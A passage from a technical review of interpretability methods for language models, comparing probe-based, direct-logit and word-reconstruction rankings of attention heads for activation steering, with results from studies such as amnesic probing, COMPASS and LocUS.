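The two probes tag words equally well, but the non-linear one can also memorise nearly all the random tags. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could account for the higher accuracy there.

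*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to AUROC. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, to test how well a probe can identify positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. For all 50 probes at the layers in the paper's main analysis, AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

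The same controls work for single heads, with the template, topic or answer letter in place of position. In the template example at the start of this section, shuffling labels within each template leaves 80% of the positives in one template. The head that detects only the template scores 0.80 before and after the shuffle, so its selectivity is zero. It is simpler to compare positive and negative examples only within the same template, where this head would score 0.5.

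The control task has to use a feature that training and test examples share. If each question gets its own random label and all of a question's examples go on the same side of the split, no probe can predict the labels of the test questions. Every head then scores about 0.5 on the control task, and subtracting 0.5 from every head's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out another weakness of random labels. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike the real one. For heads, low selectivity shows that a head contains the unwanted feature, but not that its probe relied on that feature to predict the real label. Shuffling within groups tests for that reliance more directly.

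### Removing the property

Controls on the probe can't show whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from BERT's final activations and measuring how well the model could still predict words. Their method trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

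Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
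| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing this information from BERT did not harm its performance. Removing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The result for grammatical dependency is much less informative, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything. Probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the model, although the comparison covered only six properties.

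Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer need them at the end. Similarly, a label may matter somewhere in the model but not at the attention head being probed.

They also checked whether removal had damaged anything besides the property by giving the later part of the model the correct property values and retraining it. This restored word prediction to 92.7% for fine part of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical dependency, so removing grammatical dependency had destroyed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated probes with two methods intended to remove the property more precisely.

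For a label with two classes, the per-head version needs only one direction. The researcher calculates the head's mean-difference direction $v$ and removes it from the head output, the same way Aamir and Bin Adil removed directions from the residual stream. Both classes then have the same average output on the examples used to calculate $v$, and a logistic regression can do no better on those examples than a constant guess. The researcher then runs the rest of the model, measures the behaviour, and compares the result with that of removing a random direction from the same head. Other heads may carry the same information, so the test is worth repeating on all top-K heads together.

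Removing the direction $v$ tests whether the model uses it but doesn't settle what it represents. If the label and the template always occur together, $v$ contains both, and a change in behaviour could come from removing either.

### Steering towards a letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* separates an answer's meaning from the letter that stands for it. Its main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviours in context and labels them taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. In the prompts used to select heads and calculate directions, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A head that separates taboo from expected at the last token before the answer might therefore encode the judgement, or only whether the next token should be A or C.

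The study reproduced Li and colleagues' method on four models, using mean-difference directions and testing 8 to 48 heads and strengths from 5 to 20. It then kept the heads, directions and strength fixed and changed what the letters meant. With A now standing for expected and C for taboo, steering from taboo towards expected should favour A if the steering follows meaning, and C if it follows the original letters.

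The table shows the average effect of steering in the three models where it worked under the original letters. Each number is the change in the log-probability of the target answer relative to the answer it should replace, minus the effect of random directions.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the intended meaning | Effect on the original letter |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 7.54 | 7.54 |
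| Expected, taboo, normal | −2.19 | 6.26 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | −3.05 | 6.28 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 0.14 | 6.27 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 1.71 | 7.34 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | −0.56 | 6.35 |

Steering favoured the original letters under every mapping, and in three of the five new mappings it pushed the model away from the intended meaning. If steering only raised or lowered particular letters by fixed amounts, its effect on meaning would average zero over all six mappings, because each letter would stand for each label equally often. If it followed only meaning, the effect would be 7.54 every time. The average was 0.60, so by this rough calculation only about 8% of the original gain followed the meaning of the answer.

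Llama-3.1-8B is missing from these averages. Its best head had a validation accuracy of 0.785, which is too high to be luck. With up to 512 validation examples per comparison, the best of 128 heads with no signal should reach only about 0.56. But no combination of head count and strength gave a positive average gain, even with the original letters. The chosen setting, 8 heads at a strength of 5, was the weakest one available.

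In the same study, adding a mean-difference direction to the residual stream did steer Llama on these items, so the likely cause of the failure is the selected heads or their directions. Excluding Llama also means the table covers only cases where the method appeared to succeed.

Further experiments on the residual stream show that the dependence on letters varies with the token position where directions are calculated. Directions from the last token before the answer favoured the original letters by 0.218 on a probability scale, compared with only 0.004 for directions from the end of the scenario, before the question and options. Reading activations earlier removed the dependence on letters, but control over meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007.

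Letters don't dominate in every task. In residual-stream steering on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, letters had a larger effect than meaning in three models, and meaning had the larger effect in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, meaning had the larger average effect under all five new mappings.

### Data that separate the explanations

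A good dataset breaks the link between the behaviour and each likely shortcut, so that a head using only the shortcut scores about 0.5.

| Possible shortcut | Data that test it |
|---|---|
| Topic or setting | Pairs with the same topic and different labels |
| Template or format | Every template with both labels, in equal proportions |
| Answer letter | Every assignment of letters to answers |
| Telltale words in the reply | Activations from before the reply |
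| Quirks of one dataset | A second dataset from a different source |

Matched pairs hold most of the text constant and change only what determines the label. In NormBank, both members of a pair share the setting and the behaviour, so a head that detects only boats or cooking can't tell them apart. A natural metric is the share of pairs in which the positive example scores higher. But matching removes only shortcuts based on features that both members share. The steering directions in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* came from matched pairs and still followed the letters.

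Matched pairs can also test what an intervention does. In the same study, steering the residual stream with the original letters made the models 1.5 percentage points worse at ranking the two contexts in a pair correctly, relative to steering with random directions. The vector raised the target answer's score but didn't make the models better at distinguishing when that answer applied.

Swapping the letters addresses the shortcut that matching left in place. The study calculated a direction under each of the six mappings and averaged them. This reduced the gain from 4.62 to 1.26 with the original letters, but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models had to answer with the label itself. On average across the four models, steering now followed meaning more than letters, although in Mistral it still followed the letters slightly more. Researchers could rank heads on the same mixture of mappings,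 where a head that responds only to the letter would score 0.5.

Testing a probe on a second dataset can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought of. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on one set of harmful prompts and tested them on others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of a classifier trained on BeaverTailsEval fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on the harmful prompts in HarmBench. This is partly due to a badly placed threshold, since the classifier flagged only 14.0% of the harmless prompts in another dataset, Dolly. But the loss is also large when measured by AUROC. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, flagging 29.0% of HarmBench and 14.0% of Dolly corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. A classifier trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 7.5% of HarmBench and 5.8% of Dolly, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.54.

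Transfer is weaker evidence when both datasets share a shortcut. NormBank and MNLI prompts both use the options A, B and C, so a head that tracks only the option letters could do well on both. Changing the form of the answer tests this. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also tested published residual-stream directions on two Llama-2 models. A refusal direction strongly raised the score of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but it didn't increase refusals when the models wrote freely. A sycophancy direction didn't reliably raise the multiple-choice score, but it increased sycophancy in free responses by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

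## Why can a readable head have no influence on the output?

A probe's score depends only on a head's outputs and the labels, so a head can rank first even if the rest of the model doesn't use those outputs. Even when the model does use them, the direction that gives the probe its high score may not be the one that changes the answer.

### A score that stops at the head

Suppose two heads each output +1 for texts with the behaviour and −1 for texts without it, plus normally distributed noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in head A and 1.5 in head B. Head A's output has no effect on the answer. Each unit of head B's output raises the answer's logit (its score before the softmax) by 2.

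| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between classes, in noise standard deviations | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Total standard deviation of the output | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| Change in logit per unit of output | 0 | 2 |
| Change in logit for a shift of one total standard deviation | 0 | 3.6 |

The AUROCs follow from the Gaussian relation. The total standard deviation is larger than the noise because the label also makes the output vary. A rise of 3.6 in the logit would raise an answer's probability from 10% to about 80%. A ranking by AUROC puts head A first, but its effect on the output is zero, so increasing the steering strength would not help.

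For a head with many outputs and a small shift, the change in the logit is approximately

$$\Delta \text{logit} \approx \alpha\,\sigma\,(g \cdot v)$$

where $\alpha\sigma v$ is the shift from Li and colleagues' formula and $g$ lists how much the logit changes per unit of each number in the head output. The output projection and all later layers determine $g$. The AUROC depends on the average outputs of the two classes and on the noise around them, so two heads can have identical AUROCs and completely different $g$.

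When two heads encode the label equally strongly, the noisier one has the lower AUROC but also gets the larger push, because $\sigma$ in the formula includes the noise. If head A's output affected the answer as strongly as head B's, the same intervention would raise the logit by only 2.1 through head A, compared with 3.6 through head B.

In a real model, $g \cdot v$ can be close to zero if the output projection shrinks the direction, or if later layers don't read the part of the residual stream that the direction reaches. Position matters too, because a head's output at one token can influence later tokens only if later heads attend to that token. Li and colleagues trained their probes at the last token of a finished answer. If a head's output there indicates that the answer is false, it comes too late to change the answer, and the head's output while the model is still writing may have little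 to do with truth.

### Filters and patterns

The score and the steering vector can be based on different directions, as in the earlier example of a head with two correlated outputs. The class averages differ by (1, 0), and the noise in the two outputs has a variance of one and a correlation of 0.9. The best probe points along (1, −0.9) and has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 along the mean difference.

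The later layers determine which direction steers better. The table shows how much the logit changes for a shift of length one, under four assumptions about $g$.

| Sensitivity of the logit, $g$ | Shift along the mean difference | Shift along the probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.67 |
| (1, −0.9) | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The probe's AUROC is 0.95 in every row. Shifting along the probe's weights steers better than shifting along the mean difference only in the last row, where the later layers happen to combine the two numbers as the probe does. If the later layers add the two numbers, a shift along the probe's weights almost cancels out. If they use only the second number, a shift along the mean difference has no effect, and a shift along the probe's weights moves the answer in the wrong direction.

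Neuroscientists met the same problem when they interpreted classifiers trained on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a **filter**, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a **pattern**, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel. In one of their examples, the class averages differ only in channel 1, but the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because it uses channel 2 to cancel noise. They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut the wrong tissue.

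For a linear classifier, multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern. In the two-number example, multiplying (1, −0.9) by the covariance within each class gives (0.19, 0), which points along the difference between the class means. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction between filter and pattern to directions that represent concepts in neural networks, and shows that with two classes the pattern is the difference between the class means.

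Li and colleagues ranked heads by how well their filters (the probe weights) worked, but got their best results by steering with patterns (the mean differences between classes). The score in a heatmap therefore describes a different vector from the one the intervention adds. Also reporting the AUROC along the mean-difference direction would show how much of a head's score depends on cancelling noise.

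A pattern doesn't prove influence either, as the third row of the table shows. It describes how the head's output differs between the classes, which depends on the layers before the head. One reason to expect patterns to steer better than filters is that when the label changes in ordinary text, the head's output changes on average by the mean difference. Any later layer that uses the head to track the label must therefore respond to that change. A shift along the filter, however, produces combinations of values that are rare in ordinary text. In the example, a shift of length one is one standard deviation of the noise along the mean difference, but about three along the probe weights.

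### Probing and steering along one family of directions

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the mean difference scored better than the probe weights, but it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than four times as much, so part of its advantage could have come from a stronger intervention. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared directions with the side effect held equal.

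Sadeghi and Becker used the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, a little before the middle layer, with true and false TruthfulQA answers and positive and negative Yelp reviews as labelled texts. For each model and concept, they calculated directions with the formula that Gulati and Wunder used to score heads, $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that corrects for noise, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They tested 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, where $\tau$ is the average variance per dimension within a class, plus the mean difference itself.

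The side effect was the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, measured on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each model and concept, all directions were compared at the same KL divergence, which ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

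Probing worked best with $\lambda$ between $\tau$ and $3\tau$, where held-out AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 when the probe used the mean difference. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe in all six combinations of model and concept. Repeating the test at ten depths gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases.

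The size of the gap is less consistent. This table shows the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the effect of the mean difference. In the original test, the best probes were at or near $\lambda = \tau$. In the matched version, where the probe and the steering test used texts in the same format, the best sentiment probes were at $3\tau$ to $10\tau$ in Qwen and $32\tau$ in Llama.

| Model | Truthfulness | Truthfulness, matched | Sentiment | Sentiment, matched |
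|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, a direction with almost perfect AUROC had less than a third of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, steering with the best probes worked about as well as steering with the mean difference in the original test. On new data, intermediate directions did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but with matched texts that gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The figure of 1.30 for Gemma is mostly due to the mean difference's effect dropping from 0.56 to 0.19 nats when Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt.

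They also tested a simple explanation, in which only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of a push along them was in other directions. The fixed budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard to compensate. The predicted curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones, but the predictions for Gemma were consistently too low. Gemma's mean difference has a large component that neither separates the classes nor steers the model.

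Steering towards "unknown", which makes a model decline to answer, had similar effects with the probe direction and the mean difference in two of the three models. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied between samples, the probe direction raised the share of refusals by 28 percentage points in Qwen, and the mean difference raised it by 30. Both raised it by 18 points in Gemma. In Llama, the probe direction raised it by 32 points and the mean difference by 44.

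These results don't transfer directly to attention heads. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples for estimating the residual stream's covariance than its thousands of dimensions, while a head output has only about 128 dimensions. Their budget was also about a hundredth of the side effect of Li and colleagues' best edit, and at that budget the mean difference changed the truthfulness margin by only 0.33 to 0.60 nats. Still, both studies found that the mean difference steers towards truth better than a probe does. Sadeghi and Becker's design rules out a larger general disturbance as the reason, at least on neutral text.

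### Readable without influence, and the reverse

Removing a direction tests its influence more directly than adding one. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a direction from the residual stream of models trained on both text and images, then gave the models text-only problems. The direction was the average activation for text minus the average for image content. If the models use it for spatial reasoning, accuracy should fall on problems such as following a walking route, but not on logic problems.

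In BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images, a direction from the understanding pathway distinguished navigation problems from logic problems with an accuracy of 0.73, clearly better than random directions. But removing it did not harm spatial problems more than logic problems. The difference was −7.3 percentage points, meaning that logic problems were harmed slightly more, though this could be chance. The direction may still affect the output. It lies close to the direction in which BAGEL's activations vary most, so removing it can damage many abilities at once.

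The reverse occurred in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the direction at layer 8 cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5%, while accuracy on a logic task rose by two points. None of 100 random directions had a comparable effect. Yet a probe restricted to this direction distinguished navigation from logic problems with only 0.540 accuracy, while random directions averaged 0.825. Ranking by probe accuracy would have put this direction below most random ones.

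The contrast in Qwen is less clear than it appears from these numbers, because the probe and the intervention used different tasks. The probe's task was to recognise navigation problems, and removing the direction hardly affected Qwen's accuracy on those. A more relevant test measured what probes could read within navigation problems, such as whether the walker ends up ahead of or behind the starting point. Probes on the influential directions mostly did poorly at this too, while probes on the full activations reached accuracies of 0.83 to 0.90 across ten models.

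At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a probe on the direction alone was 100% accurate, and removing the direction lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points without harming performance on the logic task. But a probe on the full activations was 100% accurate at every layer, because the two kinds of problem use different words. Ranking the 32 layers by the full probe's accuracy would therefore not have distinguished layer 5 from the others.

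Influence also depends on the kind of intervention. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, where removing the direction was so damaging, adding a fixed amount of it changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses the direction close to its limit, and that the useful signal is in how the activation varies from token to token. Adding the same vector at every token leaves that variation intact. Inference-Time Intervention also adds a constant vector, so it could fail even at a head the behaviour depends on.

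### Why scores don't add up over a set

Researchers usually alter several heads at once, and the scores of single heads are a poor guide to how a set of them will work together. If ten heads like head B each have an AUROC of 0.83 and their noise is independent, averaging their outputs gives an AUROC above 0.99. If all ten copy the same noisy signal from an earlier layer, the average still has an AUROC of 0.83. The heatmap looks the same in both cases. Guo and colleagues found that the 32 heads in a layer hold only about four to six independent signals, which suggests that real models are often closer to the second case.

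Selecting heads by AUROC can fill the set with copies of one signal and leave out more useful heads. If a model has ten heads like A and one like B, the ten with the highest AUROC all carry the same signal, which doesn't affect the answer, so intervening on them does nothing. Adding the eleventh head, the one like B, would raise the logit by 3.6. A researcher can avoid selecting copies by adding heads one at a time, each time keeping the head that most improves a joint probe. This gives a more varied set, but the selection still depends only on what a probe can read.

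Heads that carry copies of the same signal can still be useful for steering. If later layers add up the contributions of ten such heads, shifting all ten has ten times the effect of shifting one. If later layers respond only to the largest of the ten, shifting the other nine adds nothing. Removing one copy would then make little difference, although removing all ten would destroy the signal. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head, which further hides its importance.

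Emu3, another model in Zhang and colleagues' study, shows how hard it is to identify redundant copies of a signal. Removing the image–text direction in the first eight layers or in the last eight harmed the same tasks to similar degrees, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of redundant copies. But removing the direction in the early layers alone reduced navigation accuracy from 41.6% to zero. An independent copy in the late layers should have prevented that, so the late signal, if it is real, probably depends on the early one. The effect of removing the direction in the late layers also vanished when they recalculated it from real images.

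A head with a low score can still influence the output if later layers combine it with another head. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel contains the signal plus a strong distractor, such as a heartbeat, and a neighbouring channel contains only the distractor. Suppose head C outputs the label, as +1 or −1, plus a distractor with a standard deviation of 3, and head D outputs the distractor alone. Head C has an AUROC of 0.68 and head D has 0.50, but subtracting D from C recovers the label perfectly. If the later layers do this subtraction, changing D's output by one unit changes the answer as much as changing C's by one unit.

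Leaving out head D is reasonable when steering with a mean difference, because D's average output is the same in both classes, so the labelled examples give no direction to steer it in. But it would be a mistake to leave D out when looking for the heads that the behaviour depends on, because without D the distractor would obscure the signal.

Shifting one head's output can also affect the logit only when another head's output is shifted too. Suppose a later neuron adds 4 to the logit for every unit by which the sum of two heads' outputs exceeds 1, and both outputs start at 0. Raising just one output by 1 doesn't change the logit, but raising both by 1 adds 4. Testing heads one at a time, with either probes or interventions, would miss this pair.

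### When reading and influence should agree

Readability and influence most clearly go together when there is a bottleneck. If information about the label can reach the answer only through one head, and the answer depends on that information, the head has to be both readable and influential. Using the model's own answers as labels doesn't guarantee that a readable head is influential. An earlier layer could send the same signal to heads A and B, and only B might pass it on to the answer. Probes on both heads would then predict the model's answer, even though A doesn't affect it.

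If a head's noise is equally large in all directions, its probe weights and mean difference point in the same direction, so its AUROC also applies to the vector that the intervention adds. Ranking heads by AUROC then matches their influence only if the later layers are about equally sensitive to each head's direction and the differences in AUROC don't come mainly from noise, because the intervention's scaling gives noisier heads a larger push.

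A head's readability is more likely to match its influence on the output when the head is read just before the model answers, because few steps remain between the head and the output. This may be why the heads selected in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* had such a strong effect on the answer letters in three of its four models, although the method failed in the fourth despite reading at the same position.

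## Do scores based on what a head writes towards the output pick better heads?

Some newer methods rank heads by what they write, rather than by what a probe can read from them. These methods follow a head's contribution through the output projection and measure how far it points towards particular words or a vector that represents a concept. Like probe ranking, they need only ordinary runs of the model, without trial interventions.

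### The direct path to the output

The unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits, has one row $u_y$ for each token $y$. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the stream. Since the stream is a sum of contributions, so is the logit. Leaving normalisation aside, a head with output $o$ adds

$$u_y \cdot W_O\, o$$

to the logit of $y$. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate how it differs from looking at attention weights. In their example, a model has to answer "Yuki" on the basis of a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

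The same calculation can score a steering vector. A shift of one standard deviation along $v$ adds $W_O \sigma v$ to the stream, so its direct effect on a logit with direction $u$ is

$$s = u \cdot W_O\, (\sigma v)$$

In the earlier formula for the effect of steering, $g$ was the sensitivity of the logit to each number in the head output. The direct score replaces $g$ with $W_O^\top u$, which is exact only if no later layer responds to the shift. Unlike AUROC, the score depends on the size and direction of the head's contribution.

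### Ranking by the shift in next-token logits

*COMPASS* uses this score to make models better at maths problems:

1. The model answers training problems under a prompt that asks for the answer without an explanation, and a grader marks each answer correct or incorrect.
2. For every head, the method computes the mean-difference direction between the two groups at the last prompt token, and the standard deviation along it.
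3. It counts how often each token opens a correct answer and how often it opens an incorrect one. In the paper's example, correct answers tend to open with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign.
4. It adds up the rows of the unembedding matrix, weighted by the differences between these frequencies, to get the target direction $u$.
5. It scores each head by $s$ and steers the top eight.

Scores from distant layers are not comparable, so the method first picks a band of layers. It adds up the positive scores in each layer. The total is near zero for the first two thirds of the model and rises steeply near the end. The method picked only the last layer for Llama-3.1-8B and the last two for Qwen3-4B.

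The table compares the accuracy of models steered this way with that of models steered by Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which used the eight heads with the most accurate probes.

| Model | Benchmark | No steering | ITI | *COMPASS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0% | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
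| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0% | 44.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

ITI did worse than no steering in eight of the nine cases. According to the paper's text, it lowered Llama's score on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6% and Qwen's from 53.8% to 30.6%. The unsteered scores in the paper's table are slightly different, but the drops are large either way.

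These drops are limited evidence about probe-selected heads. Both methods used mean-difference directions, and the paper reports ITI's best result for $\alpha$ between 8 and 32. Accuracy has to return to the unsteered level as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so if the best strength in that range is far worse than no steering, the range started too high. *IDEEA* used strengths between 2 and 6 for the same method.

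The effect of a given $\alpha$ also depends on depth. When *COMPASS* compares its own bands of layers, it accounts for this by matching the total length of the vectors added to the stream, and it picks the band and strength on 300 separate problems. ITI was tested with a fixed list of strengths and could use heads anywhere in the model, so a shift of eight standard deviations could pass through many more layers. The comparison therefore shows that strong steering of probe-selected heads works badly, but not that steering them would fail at a suitable strength.

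A more direct test of the selection compares the selected heads with random heads from the same layer. On MATH-500, Llama solved 45.0% of the problems when the selected heads were steered, 41.1% with random heads, and 40.8% without steering. The gap between selected and random heads is about 20 problems out of 500. Stronger steering may explain part of it, since heads that add long vectors tend to score higher and the control kept $\alpha$ the same instead of the total length of the added vectors.

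On GSM8K the effect is much larger. Steering only the single best head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and reversing the direction at all selected heads lowered it to 46.8%. The heads clearly influence the output, but their effect may be quite simple. The prompt includes an instruction not to explain the answer, but the steered model opens with "To" and works through the problem anyway. Llama's average answer grew from 93 to 143 tokens. A vector added in the last layer acts much like a fixed bonus for certain tokens, because only one MLP, a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix come after it. A useful control would be to make the unsteered model begin every answer with "To", which might recover much of the gain without choosing any heads.

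### Reconstructing a head from a list of words

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, score a head by how well a few words describe what it writes. They start with a list of words on a topic, such as the names of countries, and take the corresponding rows of the unembedding matrix. An algorithm then picks the row that best matches the head's contributions over many texts, subtracts what that row explains, picks the next, and so on, typically for 50 rounds. If $Y$ holds the head's contributions and $\hat{Y}$ their reconstruction from the chosen words, the score is the explained share

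$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - \hat{Y} \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

In Mistral-7B, the words that best described one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". To test the ranking, Basile and colleagues flipped the sign of the top heads' outputs. Flipping eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, clearly lowered the model's performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country, and lowered it less on other questions. Flipping random heads from the same layers made no significant difference. Flipping heads chosen by their average direct contribution to the country names lowered performance equally on both kinds of question. The simplest form of direct attribution can therefore mislead, because a head that raises the logits of many words at once can score well for countries without being specific to them.

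The ranking also worked for toxicity. Flipping 32 heads chosen by the ranking reduced the number of toxic replies to one set of prompts to 49% of the original, compared with 68% for heads chosen by average contribution and 95% for random heads. On a second set, the figures were 66%, 71% and 113%.

### LocUS and the comparison with probes

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, turned this score into a steering method, LocUS, and compared it with ITI. They built the word list automatically from about 140 words whose frequencies differ most between positive and negative examples. They kept every head whose score was more than two standard deviations above the model's average, which gave 32 to 49 heads in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within each head, they restricted the mean-difference vector to the directions of 20 of the words. A variant, LocUS-h, uses the same heads without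 this restriction.

The table shows the share of toxic replies, the share of positive continuations of film reviews, and a sycophancy score from 0 to 100. Lower is better throughout. The numbers in parentheses are perplexities on Wikipedia text, which rise as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary language. ITI used the same number of heads as LocUS-h.

| Model and task | No steering | ITI | LocUS-h | LocUS |
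|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, toxicity | 23.7% (7.2) | 10.2% (8.1) | 0.3% (13.0) | 2.0% (8.2) |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 63.0% (6.8) | 44.4% (6.8) | 1.2% (11.2) | 0.9% (11.6) |
| Mistral-7B, sycophancy | 66.5 (7.2) | 58.5 (7.6) | 59.3 (8.3) | 52.0 (8.7) |
| DeepSeek-7B, toxicity | 24.1% (10.7) | 33.2% (11.0) | 3.6% (12.8) | 2.6% (13.5) |
| DeepSeek-7B, sentiment | 65.8% (8.3) | 20.2% (8.5) | 1.3% (12.9) | 0.7% (13.8) |
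| DeepSeek-7B, sycophancy | 57.0 (10.7) | 37.4 (11.4) | 31.5 (12.7) | 14.9 (20.4) |
| Llama-8B, toxicity | 13.2% (9.4) | 14.5% (9.8) | 1.6% (12.1) | 2.0% (14.3) |
| Llama-8B, sentiment | 67.5% (8.5) | 18.5% (8.8) | 7.0% (16.1) | 11.9% (13.6) |
| Llama-8B, sycophancy | 80.9 (9.4) | 82.1 (9.8) | 82.2 (11.0) | 83.8 (11.4) |

LocUS did better than ITI in eight of the nine cases, and LocUS-h did better than ITI in seven, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the word-based restriction. Adding the restriction to LocUS-h improved results in five cases and worsened them in four. Tallini and colleagues explain the advantage by the difference between detecting a property and writing it. In their heatmaps, many heads have accurate probes, but only a few have contributions that the listed words describe well.

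LocUS-h and ITI still differ in more than the heads they select. LocUS-h computes its vectors from activations averaged over tokens, while the ITI probes use only the last token, and Hoscilowicz and colleagues found that using several tokens was enough to improve ITI. The two methods also searched different ranges of intervention strength. ITI's range started at 5, and on two toxicity tasks ITI made the models more toxic than they were without steering, so a weaker intervention would have scored better.

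LocUS-h also has a higher perplexity than ITI in every row, so some of its advantage may come from stronger steering. The selection rule accepted any strength that at most doubled the unsteered model's perplexity. However, steering with ITI on the sentiment task lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%, while with LocUS-h it was 65.2%. Adding the same kind of vector to probe-selected, word-selected and random heads, at equal perplexity, would isolate the effect of head choice.

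The largest reduction in sycophancy, DeepSeek's drop from 57.0 to 14.9, came with almost twice the original perplexity. A language model assigned the sycophancy scores, and it may have scored some replies low because they were garbled rather than honest.

On Llama, no method changed the sycophancy score much, and Tallini and colleagues treat this as a general failure of mean-difference steering. This result therefore doesn't show which method selects better heads.

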